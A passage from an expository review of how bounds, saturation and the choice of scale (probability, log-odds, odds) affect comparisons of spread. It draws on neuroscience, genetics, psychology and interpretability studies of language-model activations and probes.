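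For most datasets they used the Fano factor, which is the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. It equals 1 if spikes occur at random around a steady rate, and a higher value suggests that the rate itself differed between repetitions. They also used 96-electrode arrays to separate variability that neurons share from noise private to each neuron. The shared part fell by 66% and 40% in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys, and by 53% and 45% in the premotor cortex of another monkey recorded on two days.

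Saturation is an obvious possible explanation for the fall in the Fano factor after a stimulus, because a stimulus usually raises firing rates. A neuron also needs a short time to recover after each spike, which makes its firing more regular at high rates. Churchland and colleagues therefore compared data with matched average rates. In four datasets, they also looked only at combinations of neuron and stimulus for which the average rate hardly changed, which made up between 27% and 49% of the total. The Fano factor fell just as clearly. If a neuron's average rate has not changed, its response curve should be about as steep as before, so saturation in that neuron is a poor explanation. Churchland and colleagues concluded that an input stabilises the state of the cortex.

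A floor effect qualifies their result. In anaesthetised monkeys, most neurons in the primary visual cortex were almost silent before the stimulus, and a firing rate near zero has almost no room to vary. In one such dataset, the average variance of the shared rates therefore rose from 77 to 190 (spikes/s)², even though the variance at any given average rate fell. In a premotor dataset, where average rates changed less, the average variance fell from 28 to 16 (spikes/s)².

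In *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas*, Ito, Brincat and colleagues (2020) argue that saturation does explain the fall in variance, but at the level of whole populations of neurons. They analysed spikes from six cortical areas in each of two monkeys during a task about motion and colour. Variance fell in five of the six areas in the first monkey and in all six in the second, while average firing rose by 0.41 and 0.50 spikes per second. They also analysed brain scans from two groups of 176 people performing seven tasks. Variance during the tasks was only about 2% below its level for the whole scan. Regions whose activity changed more, in either direction, tended to show larger falls (rank correlations of −0.32 and −0.49).

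To explain this, they simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and found that its average output followed an S-shaped curve as the input increased. At rest, the network is on the steep middle part of the curve. A task pushes it towards one of the flatter ends, where the same fluctuations in input produce smaller fluctuations in output. The simulated variability was highest without stimulation and fell as stimulation of either sign grew stronger (rank correlation −0.92).

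This curve levels off below the neurons' maximum firing rate, which they rarely reach in a living brain. Ito and colleagues attribute the ceiling mainly to inhibitory neurons that restrain the others as activity grows. The circuit therefore produces the ceiling, and other brain areas receive the compressed output. Ito and colleagues suggest that the compression helps by suppressing background activity while a task signal passes between areas.

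Ito and colleagues respond that the evidence from matched firing rates concerned individual neurons within a local population. In their simulations of whole populations, the average and the variance moved together, and they argue that the two cannot be separated at that level. The two accounts may be compatible. Churchland and colleagues found that the fall in variability depended on whether the stimulus drove the population as a whole, and a population that saturates could send weaker shared fluctuations even to neurons whose own averages stay the same. But the S-shaped curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism because, as Ito and colleagues say, it can summarise several, including inhibitory feedback and neural adaptation.

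Other models produce the same fall in variability for different reasons. In *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, the momentary activity of the cortex is a sample from the possible interpretations of an image. A high-contrast image leaves less uncertainty, so the samples vary less, and their spread carries information. If this model is right, correcting the fall as a measurement artefact would discard information that the brain uses. The model predicts a fall even for images to which a cell responds weakly. *Where's the Noise?* reproduces the fall in a network with no random noise. It also cites recordings from a motion-sensitive area in which the fall was largest for the direction that produced the highest average rate, as saturation would predict.

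### Unequal variance as a sign of a hidden interaction

Genetics offers a different reason to take unequal spread seriously. Castaldi, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for interaction effects in gene expression data*, studied how the activity of a gene depends on the genetic variant that a person carries and on other factors. In simplified form, their model is

Y = aG + bE + cGE + ε

Here Y is the gene's activity, G is the number of copies of the variant (0, 1 or 2), E is another factor and ε is random variation. The coefficient c measures the interaction, which is how much the effect of E changes with G. If E is independent of G, the variance of Y among people with the same G is

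(b + cG)² × variance of E + variance of ε

Without an interaction, c is 0 and the variance is the same in all three groups. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and both variances on the right equal to 1, the three groups have variances of 2, 3.25 and 5. A researcher who had never measured E would still see the difference, and geneticists have proposed using such differences to search for interactions.

The same reasoning could apply to activations, though Castaldi and colleagues worked only with genes. Suppose half the prompts in each condition describe the speaker's own distress and half describe someone else's. If the average distress projection differs between the two halves by 1 in mild prompts but by only 0.2 in severe ones, the severe prompts will have a narrower spread, other things being equal. The narrower spread would be a clue that the model responds less to whose distress it is when the distress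 is severe.

Finding the hidden factor is harder than detecting that one may exist. In simulations, Castaldi and colleagues found that when there was a strong interaction with an unmeasured factor, standard tests produced too many false positives for interactions with unrelated factors. A researcher who tested prompt length, topic and tone could therefore find several interactions that do not exist. Correcting for unequal variances largely solved the problem, but only with samples of about 1,000 or more and reasonably common variants.

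A bound can also create an interaction. If severity and speaker have separate, additive effects on the latent value, a sigmoid makes the speaker's effect smaller near the ceiling. Unequal variance therefore counts as evidence about the network only if it is present before any squashing that the researcher added.

### The inputs to a compressed site

Real compression at one site does not show that the inputs to that site differed in spread. In the Gemma 2 example, the two sets of attention logits had the same standard deviation before the cap, so one condition was more uniform only after the cap. A claim that the network represents a condition "more uniformly" has to specify where in the network this holds.

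The same uncertainty affects the factor of 1.9 that remains in the distress example after the sigmoid is removed. Earlier layers may have received equally varied signals from both sets of prompts and compressed one of them, or the severe prompts may have been more alike from the start. The latent values could look the same either way. Plateau experiments avoid this problem because the researchers introduce the variation themselves and know its size. With natural prompts, a researcher would have to measure the spread in both conditions before and after the step thought to compress it.

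*Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* compares the fall in variability in these two brain regions in monkeys. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex, so a smaller fall in the thalamus suggests that the cortex adds some of the reduction. The comparison is imperfect because the cortex also sends signals back to the thalamus, and any fall in the thalamus could be passed on to the cortex.

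## The view that the answer depends on the scale chosen

Those who consider saturation a measurement artefact favour comparing spread on the latent scale, while those who consider it a property of the network favour the scale that later layers receive. A third view, from measurement theory (the study of what numbers can represent), is that the question of which condition has more spread has no answer until someone specifies a scale, and that an unbounded scale isn't automatically better than a bounded one.

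The distress scores show how much can depend on the choice of scale. A researcher can express a score p as a probability, as odds (p/(1 − p)), or as log-odds, and can convert any of these into the others.

| Scale | Mild prompts | Width | Severe prompts | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Log-odds | −0.85 to 0.85 | 1.69 | 2.59 to 3.48 | 0.89 |
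| Odds | 0.43 to 2.33 | 1.90 | 13.3 to 32.3 | 19.0 |

The mild range is wider than the severe range in probability and log-odds, but the severe range is ten times as wide in odds. Earlier sections treated the factor of 1.9 in log-odds as the part of the difference that the sigmoid could not explain. That is correct if log-odds are the right scale, but that still has to be justified.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

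Psychologists met this problem in research on memory. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. A researcher uses the chance of a correct answer as an indicator of how much information is left in memory. That chance falls further in the second condition, so the researcher concludes that people forget faster there. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate the chance of a correct answer to the information left. With two of them, memory also fades faster in the second condition. With the third, it fades equally fast in both, and with the fourth, it fades faster in the first.

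The pattern in this experiment is an interaction between time and condition, which a change of scale can create or remove. A shift of 1 in log-odds moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.953 to 0.982. An intervention with the same effect on the log-odds in two conditions can therefore appear to have about eight times the effect in one of them when measured in probability. According to Loftus, only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions differs between levels of another factor, remain under every increasing change of scale.

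The problem can also arise without a ceiling. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, regard ceiling and floor effects as one form of a more general problem, that the measured quantity is rarely a linear function of the quantity of interest. They borrow an example from Loftus about a 100 km drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14, although the speed rises by 10 km/h each time.

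They also checked whether psychologists knew that a change of scale can remove some interactions. They showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that one of the interactions could be removed this way. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they examined mentioned the issue. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors, of which only four were clear crossovers. They classified 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report enough tests.

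Another 42 of the 66 were borderline cases, in which one factor seemed to have no effect in one condition. A strictly increasing change of scale cannot turn a zero effect into a nonzero one, but a condition near a ceiling may show no effect because the effect is too small to detect there. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a condition that is too easy or too hard.

### What every increasing scale preserves

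Some comparisons depend only on the order of the values, so they come out the same on any increasing scale. Changing the scale doesn't change which of two prompts scores higher, or which prompts are at the median and the 90th percentile. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also stays the same, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen value from one condition exceeds a randomly chosen value from the other.

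Standard deviations, variances and differences between means do change with the scale, and even the order of two means can reverse. Suppose condition A contains scores of 0.5 and 0.99, and condition B contains two scores of 0.8. The mean is higher in B on the probability scale (0.80 against 0.745) but higher in A on the log-odds scale (2.30 against 1.39). Loftus treated each condition as a single value, and this change of scale cannot reverse the order of two single values.

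A change of scale is guaranteed to leave the AUC unchanged only if the new score is an increasing function of the old one. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well the confidence of ten small image classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was the highest softmax probability minus the second highest. Dividing all the logits by about 15 reduced the average AUC from 0.841 to 0.789, even though the order of the logits within each image stayed the same.

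Confidence can be measured as the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. Rescaling the logits can change which of two images ranks as more confident, because this gap depends on every logit, not just the top two. For example, an image with logits of 2, 1 and −1 has a confidence of 0.45, and one with logits of 2, 0.9 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.40. Dividing every logit by ten changes these to 0.036 and 0.037, so the second image now ranks higher. With only two possible answers, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so rescaling cannot change the ranking.

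### Nested ranges

A difference in spread can also survive every change of scale. Suppose the 10th and 90th percentiles are a₁₀ and a₉₀ in condition A, and b₁₀ and b₉₀ in condition B, and that B's range lies inside A's. An increasing function f keeps the four values in order:

f(a₁₀) ≤ f(b₁₀) ≤ f(b₉₀) ≤ f(a₉₀)

The outer two values are at least as far apart as the inner two, so A's range is at least as wide as B's on the new scale. A's range is strictly wider if f is strictly increasing and the two ranges differ. Clipping is not strictly increasing, so it can make the ranges equally wide.

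The next table gives the widths of three ranges on the same three scales. On the log-odds scale, A runs from −2 to 3, B from 0 to 2, and C from 2 to 4.

| Scale | Width of A | Width of B | Width of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Odds | 20.0 | 6.4 | 47.2 |

B lies inside A, so A is wider on every scale. C is as wide as B in log-odds, but it extends beyond the top of A, and on the odds scale it is more than twice as wide as A. In log-odds, A runs from −2 to 3 and C runs from 2 to 4. They share the stretch from 2 to 3, so C is wider on a new scale only if the stretch from 3 to 4 is wider there than the stretch from −2 to 2. This requires the new scale to be, on average, more than four times as steep between 3 and 4 as between −2 and 2. A researcher can then ask whether such a scale suits the question at hand.

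This result is a case of Loftus's rule about crossovers. If B lies strictly inside A, A has the lower 10th percentile and the higher 90th percentile, so the order of the conditions reverses between those percentiles. The mild and severe distress scores do not overlap, so their order never reverses and a change of scale can favour either one.

The proof applies to ranges between percentiles but not to standard deviations, which also depend on values in the tails. A few extreme prompts could give B the larger standard deviation even if its 10–90% range lay well inside A's. Checking several ranges, such as 5–95% and 25–75%, makes the conclusion less dependent on one pair of percentiles.

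With three or more conditions, a researcher can sometimes rule out equal spread even if no range lies inside another. Loftus describes a test called double cancellation, which applies to tables with at least three rows and three columns. Take the numbers from one of his examples as percentiles:

| Condition | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
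| Q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

No increasing scale gives all three conditions the same distances between percentiles. If one did, each value on it would be the sum of a number for its condition and a number for its percentile. R's median is above Q's 90th percentile, and Q's 10th percentile is above P's median. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides would put R's 10th percentile above P's 90th, but R's 10th percentile is 0.50 and P's 90th is 0.55.

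Knowing the general shape of the readout also helps. If the readout flattens steadily as the latent value rises, and the condition with the higher scores has the wider range, then its latent range is wider too. Loftus points out that this inference can fail if the readout is S-shaped, because the curve steepens before it flattens. For a sigmoid, the inference is guaranteed only if both ranges lie above 0.5.

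### Probability against logit difference

Interpretability researchers have had to choose between scales when measuring how much a component contributes to a model's answer. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. Researchers can measure the effect as the change in the probability of "Paris" or in the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

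*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared logit difference with probability on GPT-2 models. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier work had identified two attention heads, called negative name movers, that push against the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 prompts by swapping names and patched each head in turn, logit difference detected both heads, while probability detected only one. They recommended logit difference partly because probability can miss components that make the answer worse.

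A floor is a plausible reason. If the corrupted prompt leaves the right name with log-odds of −4, its probability is 0.018. A head that lowers the log-odds by 1 reduces the probability by 0.011, while a head that raises them by 1 increases it by 0.029. For a single prompt with only two possible answers, both measures would rank the heads in the same order. The rankings can differ when more than two answers are possible or the effects are averaged over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also recommends measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work, and gives an example from GPT-2 medium in which a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in probability.

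More recently, Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three language models whether actions were acceptable, framing some questions around a rule and others around consequences. The probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark examples, so Shi also measured the effects of interventions in log-odds. Adding a vector to the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, shifted the log-odds by about 2.0 on average for rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". A shift of that size raises a probability of 0.01 to only 0.07, but raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88.

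But the log-odds can exaggerate an effect's importance for the model's decisions. In the same experiments, the intervention raised overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%. Someone who wants to know how often the model will change its answer needs the probabilities, or the answers themselves.

Bounded measures may also suit comparisons between prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind twelve tasks in two small language models. Besides the logit difference, they reported the difference between the probabilities of two answers, which must lie between −1 and 1. They consider the probability difference easier to compare across prompts that assign very different amounts of probability to the answers. Suppose one prompt gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.0001 and 0.00001. The logit difference is 2.3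 for both prompts, even though the model almost never gives either answer to the second. The probability difference is 0.81 for the first prompt and 0.00009 for the second.

Some of their tasks also have many correct answers. After "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17", any number above 60 is right, so they added up the probabilities of the right numbers and subtracted those of the wrong ones. A researcher can still use log-odds for such tasks by adding up the probabilities in each group and then taking logarithms, as Shi did with several words for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Equal steps on the shared range from −1 to 1 also differ in meaning, since a small change near 1 may correspond to a large change in log-odds.

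Researchers who use logits must still choose how to compare them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change across four options, because a component can help the correct answer by lowering the others. This changes the readout, not just the scale, so it can alter the ranking of components even within a single prompt. All of these studies compared effect sizes, not spread, but the choice of scale affects spread in the same way.

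### Whether the network has a scale of its own

Loftus allowed an exception for researchers who know the curve that connects the measurement to the quantity of interest, since they do not need to worry about all possible curves. Psychologists rarely know it, because they cannot observe the information in someone's memory. The exception could matter a great deal for neural networks, because interpretability researchers can read every activation and every step that follows.

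This suggests a reply to the whole view. Attention and feed-forward layers begin by taking weighted sums of the entries in the vector they read. If no other operation came first, moving the residual stream one unit along a direction would change each weighted sum by the same amount, wherever the move started. The raw projection would then be the natural scale, though its unit and zero point would still be arbitrary. Changing the unit multiplies both standard deviations by the same number, so their ratio would have a definite value. Squaring the projection or taking its exponential would produce a scale that the layer doesn't use.

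A layer usually receives the activation vector only after a step such as RMSNorm has divided it by its root mean square, so a comparison can give different results before and after that step. Suppose the raw projections have a standard deviation of 2 in each of two conditions, but the vector's root mean square is about 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If the projections are small compared with the vector's length, their standard deviation after normalization is about 2 in the first condition and 1 in the second.

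Normalisation can also change the order of prompts. A raw projection of 6 in a vector with a root mean square of 3 becomes 2, while a raw projection of 5 in a vector with a root mean square of 1 stays at 5. The AUC and the nested-range result found on one scale therefore may not hold on the other.

Shi's results suggest that the length of the vector matters. The strength of an added vector had no clear meaning by itself, so Shi measured it relative to the average length of the residual stream. Shi chose a strength of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B to match the ratio given by a strength of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the two had the same qualitative effects. This comparison was between models, and Shi did not test whether differences in length between conditions distort their spread.

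A defender of the reply can use the normalised projection instead, since the next layer does take weighted sums of it. This works for only one layer at a time, because another layer takes a different sum as input, divides it by a different root mean square and applies its own gains. Two layers can therefore receive different ratios of spread from the same two sets of prompts. Anyone making a claim about spread would then have to name the layer that uses the information and show that it responds to the chosen direction. Without such evidence, the log-odds of the distress probe have no special status, because the direction and its scale come from the probe's training rather than the model.

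Linear use can also favour a bounded scale. Attention multiplies the vector it copies from each token by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. Equal changes in the weight have equal effects for that step, so the natural scale is the weight, not the logit behind it. Similarly, if a model samples its next word from its probabilities, raising a word's probability by 0.1 means ten more appearances per hundred runs on average, whatever the starting point. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point about psychology, where each stage of a process may have its own proper scale.

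When there is no good argument for one scale, they suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible scales and giving more weight to patterns that appear on all of them. They warn that there is no special reason to think a transformation chosen to equalise variances represents the underlying process. Such a transformation would be especially unsuitable here, because a scale chosen to make two spreads equal cannot be used to test whether they differ. The distress scores for the severe prompts are more uniform in probability and in log-odds but not in odds. A researcher could defend using the first two scales and report the result on them, but could not call the severe prompts more uniform without naming a scale.

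## How to tell whether measurements are close enough to a bound to matter

Under all three views, a bound can narrow the spread of a readout. A few quick checks can show whether either condition is close enough to a bound to make this a serious possibility. Most of them come from research on questionnaires, and no published study appears to have validated them for the spread of activations.

### The share of values at the limit

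The simplest check is to count how many values in each condition equal the highest or lowest possible value. In questionnaire research, more than 15% of values at either bound conventionally counts as a ceiling or floor effect. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* (Virijai, Prima et al., 2026) traces this rule to McHorney and Tarlov's *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (1995) and to a later set of quality criteria that adopted it.

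McHorney and Tarlov reviewed five health questionnaires that doctors might use to follow individual patients. They wanted scores that could describe patients anywhere between disability and well-being. A questionnaire exceeded their standard if nobody scored at either limit, met it if 1% to 15% did, and failed it if more did. They stated these cut-offs in their methods without deriving them. Most of the questionnaires did poorly by this standard. In three of them, the share of patients with the best possible score averaged 20%, 23% and 37% across the scales.

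The rule was not designed for comparing spreads. For normal latent values, a hard ceiling that clips 15% of them lowers the standard deviation by only about 13%, and it has to clip about 60% to halve the standard deviation. The share of clipped values that matters therefore depends on the size of the claimed difference. A ceiling that meets McHorney and Tarlov's standard could account for a 10% difference in standard deviation but not a twofold one.

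The number of possible values also matters. If people spread their answers evenly over a four-point scale, 25% choose the top answer, which breaks the 15% rule even though answers aren't crowded at the top. On an eleven-point scale, 9% would choose it.

### Ceilings without a pile-up

A soft ceiling can strongly compress values without any of them reaching the limit. The severe distress scores run from 0.93 to 0.97, so the share at the limit of 1 is zero.

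For a sigmoid, counting the scores in the flat parts of the curve is more useful. The slope at a score p is p(1 − p), which is within 10% of its maximum for scores between about 0.34 and 0.66 and below half its maximum for scores below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. All the severe scores fall in these outer ranges, and none of the mild scores do, since they run from 0.3 to 0.7. A researcher who has the latent values can also compare the average slope in the two conditions.

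### Skew

A ceiling compresses the upper part of a distribution more than the lower part, leaving a longer lower tail. If the latent values are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sigmoid scores are symmetric when the latent mean is 0 but have a skewness of about −1.4 when it is 3, which is easy to see in a histogram. Strong negative skew in only the condition nearer the ceiling is therefore a warning sign that the ceiling is affecting the comparison.

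But a lack of skew does not rule out a ceiling. Virijai and colleagues analysed a survey of 348 trainee science teachers in Indonesia. On each of 22 questions about satisfaction with teaching, roughly half the trainees chose the top answer on a four-point scale, yet none of the questions showed significant skew. The means were about 3.5 and the standard deviations about 0.5, so nearly everyone who did not answer 4 must have answered 3. An even split between two values is symmetric, so it has no skew.

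Kurtosis, which depends on how heavy a distribution's tails are, did distinguish these questions. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and −2 for an even split between two values. The three groups of satisfaction questions had averages between −1.6 and −2.0. Virijai and colleagues describe this as excessive peakedness, but negative values indicate the opposite.

A test for skew would also fail to flag the severe distress scores. They are evenly spaced, so their skewness is zero, but their latent values have a longer upper tail that the sigmoid has compressed. Scores can also be skewed without being affected by a bound, since the latent values may be skewed for other reasons.

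### Spread against mean

If each condition contains several subgroups, such as prompts on different topics, a researcher can plot each subgroup's standard deviation against its mean. When every subgroup has the same small latent standard deviation s, the sigmoid scores have standard deviations of about s × p(1 − p), where p is the mean score, so the points form an arch that is highest in the middle of the scale. With s = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.075 at a mean of 0.5, 0.063 at 0.7, 0.027 at 0.9 and 0.014 at 0.95.

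If the subgroups from both conditions lie on one arch, their positions are enough to explain the difference in spread. If a mild subgroup and a severe subgroup have the same mean but different standard deviations, something besides position is affecting the spread. Churchland and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared neurons with matched firing rates. This comparison requires some overlap between the conditions, so in the distress example a researcher would need to add prompts of intermediate severity.

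*The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty* (Zeki, Chén and Romaya, 2018) bases a claim about the mind on a plot of this kind. The data come from an earlier brain-imaging study, in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations from −5 (ugly) to 5 (beautiful) before being scanned. After putting each person's ratings on a common scale, Zeki and colleagues found that people agreed more about the equations with higher average ratings (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was −0.55). They inferred that mathematical beauty is more like the beauty of faces, which they attribute to inherited concepts, than the beauty of buildings, which they attribute to learned concepts.

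A ceiling could produce the same pattern. On the scale from −5 to 5, the highest average rating was 3.6, for Euler's identity, and the lowest was −1.8, so the averages came much closer to the top than to the bottom. Zeki and colleagues tested this by simulating ratings that could go beyond the ends of the scale. For each rating of 5 or −5, they drew a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and moved the rating that much further from zero. This changed about 63% of the extreme ratings. Over 10,000 repetitions, the correlation was about −0.42, with a p-value of about 0.0015.

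Zeki and colleagues conclude that the association survives even a serious ceiling, although the means now accounted for about 18% of the variation in the standard deviations instead of 30%. The result also depends on how far above 5 the mathematicians would have gone, which the ratings cannot show. Adding more to the 5s would probably have weakened the correlation further. The simulation also treats a 5 for Euler's identity like a 5 for an equation that most people disliked, although ratings of a general favourite might have gone further beyond the scale. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.420 to −0.419, is so narrow because it reflects only the number of simulations and not these uncertainties.

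If a ceiling is reducing the spread, the plot should show the spread falling steeply near the top of the scale and changing little in the middle. A steady fall across the whole range would be harder to attribute to a ceiling. A single correlation cannot distinguish these patterns. The shape of the plot would also be hard to see with only 15 raters, because each standard deviation has a standard error of nearly a fifth of its size.

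### Spread as a fraction of the maximum

The Bhatia–Davis inequality gives the largest possible standard deviation at each mean, and a researcher can express the observed standard deviation as a fraction of it. In the Indonesian survey, the questions about lectures had a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50, while six questions about motivation had a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of 0.85, which is 69% larger. The maximum is 1.12 at the first mean and 1.49 at the second, so the fractions are 45% and 57%, and the second is only 26% larger than the first.

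A fraction near 100% means that nearly all the values are at the two ends of the scale. A low fraction means that the mean did not force the spread to be small, but the readout may still have compressed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum standard deviation falls by a factor of 2.3 between means of 0.5 and 0.95, while the slope of the sigmoid falls by a factor of 5.3. Dividing by the maximum therefore removes only part of the compression. In the distress example, it reduces the tenfold difference to 4.4-fold, whereas the difference in log-odds is 1.9-fold.

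### Repeating a comparison without the saturated cases

Another check is to remove the cases nearest the bound and see whether the result changes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to accuracy, not spread. The study tested 46 language models on school arithmetic problems in 15 languages, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage was smaller for larger models.

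The interaction term in a logistic regression measured how the effect of web text on the log-odds of a correct answer changed with model size. For a model of average size with reasoning off, an increase of one standard deviation in the amount of web text (on a logarithmic scale) raised the log-odds by 0.773. For a model one standard deviation larger, the increase was smaller by 0.265 (an interaction of −0.265).

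A ceiling could create such an interaction. If large models are already near 100% in English, they can improve only in other languages, and the gap between languages must close. About a quarter of the combinations of model and language had accuracy above 90%, so Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis on smaller datasets.

| Data kept | Combinations above 90% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
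| All 46 models | 171 | −0.265 |
| 29 models below 95% in English | 12 | −0.205 |
| 20 models below 90% in English | 0 | −0.188 |
| Combinations at or below 90% | 0 | −0.245 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues relied mainly on the 20 models below 90% in English. In those models, the interaction was 29% smaller but still clearly different from zero. They concluded that the ceiling accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest was real.

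The logistic model should already allow for accuracy flattening near 100%, but it does not allow for a limit below 100%. Enevoldsen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if they could not extract a number in the requested format. A model that solved every problem might therefore still have scored below 100%. A similar problem can arise with probes, whose highest score in practice may be well below 1.

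Removing data based on the outcome can itself introduce bias. Enevoldsen and colleagues point this out about the last row of the table, where they dropped individual combinations because their accuracy was high. Choosing whole models by their English accuracy is a milder form of the same problem, since the English results are also part of the analysis. It also changes the mix of models. Only three of the remaining models had run both with and without reasoning, compared with eleven in the full data, and the estimated effect of model size fell from 1.77 to 1.32. Some of the change in the interaction could come from this different mix rather than the ceiling.

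In a study of spread, discarding the highest scores would truncate the distribution and narrow it further. A researcher could instead leave out the most extreme prompts in each condition, as judged by a separate measure such as human ratings of how severe the distress is. If the difference in spread then disappears, the bound is a plausible cause, although the remaining prompts may also be more alike in other ways.

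### Whether the mean or the spread puts values near a bound

Values can lie near a bound because their average is there or because they are spread so widely that many reach it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, separated these causes in neural networks that control a simulated walking body with 80 muscles. For each muscle, the network produces a mean, and the training software adds random noise with a learned standard deviation, then clips the resulting command to the range from 0 to 1. About 89% of the commands were within 0.05 of a bound.

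He and colleagues took the situations the trained network had encountered and calculated what share of commands would lie near a bound under four combinations of mean and noise.

| Mean | Noise | Share near a bound |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | As learned | 89.07% |
| As learned | None | 83.83% |
| Set to 0.5 | As learned | 77.51% |
| Set to 0.5 | None | 0% |

Either the mean or the noise alone would have put most commands near a bound. Their separate shares add up to 161%, about 72 percentage points more than the actual share of 89%, so the 89% cannot be split into a part caused by the mean and a part caused by the noise. Before clipping, 82% of the means lay outside the permitted range.

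He and colleagues then trained networks that used the S-shaped function tanh instead of clipping. With clipping, 88% of the commands had been exactly at a bound. Tanh approaches its bounds without reaching them, so they counted a command as near a bound if it was within 5% of the range from either end. When training included a standard bonus for randomness, 71% of the commands were near a bound, compared with 61% for the mean alone and 52% for the noise alone. Without the bonus, 30% of the commands were near a bound, compared with 26% for the mean alone and 1.5% for the noise alone, so the means accounted for nearly all of them.

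The choice of 5% is arbitrary, so they repeated the calculation with margins of 1%, 2.5% and 10%. The training methods ranked the same at every margin, both by total share and by the share due to the mean alone. A smaller difference in the share due to noise reversed in one training run at margins of 1% and 2.5%. A study of probe scores near a soft ceiling could likewise report several margins.

These commands are outputs rather than internal activations, and He and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the noise. For a probe, a researcher would have to estimate the mean and spread of the latent values. In the severe distress prompts, these are about 2.99 and 0.31. The scores are near the ceiling because the latent mean is high. With no spread, every score would still be within 0.05 of the ceiling, but with a mean of 0 and the same spread, almost none would be near either bound.

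The two causes have opposite effects on the spread of the scores. If the latent values were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about 56% of the scores would be within 0.05 of a bound, roughly as many as in the severe prompts. But those scores would be divided between the two ends, and the standard deviation of all the scores would be about 0.42, compared with 0.014 for the severe prompts. A large share of scores near the bounds therefore supports the ceiling explanation for a narrow spread only if those scores are near the same bound.

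### Floors and ceilings for probe performance

Interpretability researchers also use the word "ceiling" for the best score that a probe could achieve. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes comparing each probe's performance with such a ceiling and with a floor. Performance here means R², the share of the variation in a target quantity T that the probe can predict. The floor is the best R² possible from some simple inputs O, and the ceiling is the best R² possible from the full input I:

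floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains in T once O is known. Garg calls the distance between the floor and the ceiling the headroom, and calculates how much of it the probe recovers:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. Each study reported an estimate of an effect and the estimate's sampling variance. The true effects also differed between studies, and the model had to infer how much from the scatter of the results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on this between-study variation. The simple inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input added the reported effects. Garg then gave the largest model data in which sampling noise was the main source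 of scatter.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell along with R², because the noisier results contain less information about the hidden variation. The probe still recovered about the same share of what was available, and Garg concludes that R² dropped because the data had lost information, not because the representation was damaged. The model's answers did get worse, however. On the original data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator given the hidden variation. On the noisier data, the error of all but the smallest models was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the model has to infer the hidden variation, but a stable share of headroom does not show that the model uses the information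 equally well.

Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models, using only surface features of the input, such as short sequences of letters or words.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | R² |
| Othello discs, as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | accuracy |
| Othello discs, as the player's own or the opponent's | 0.81 | 0.99 | accuracy |
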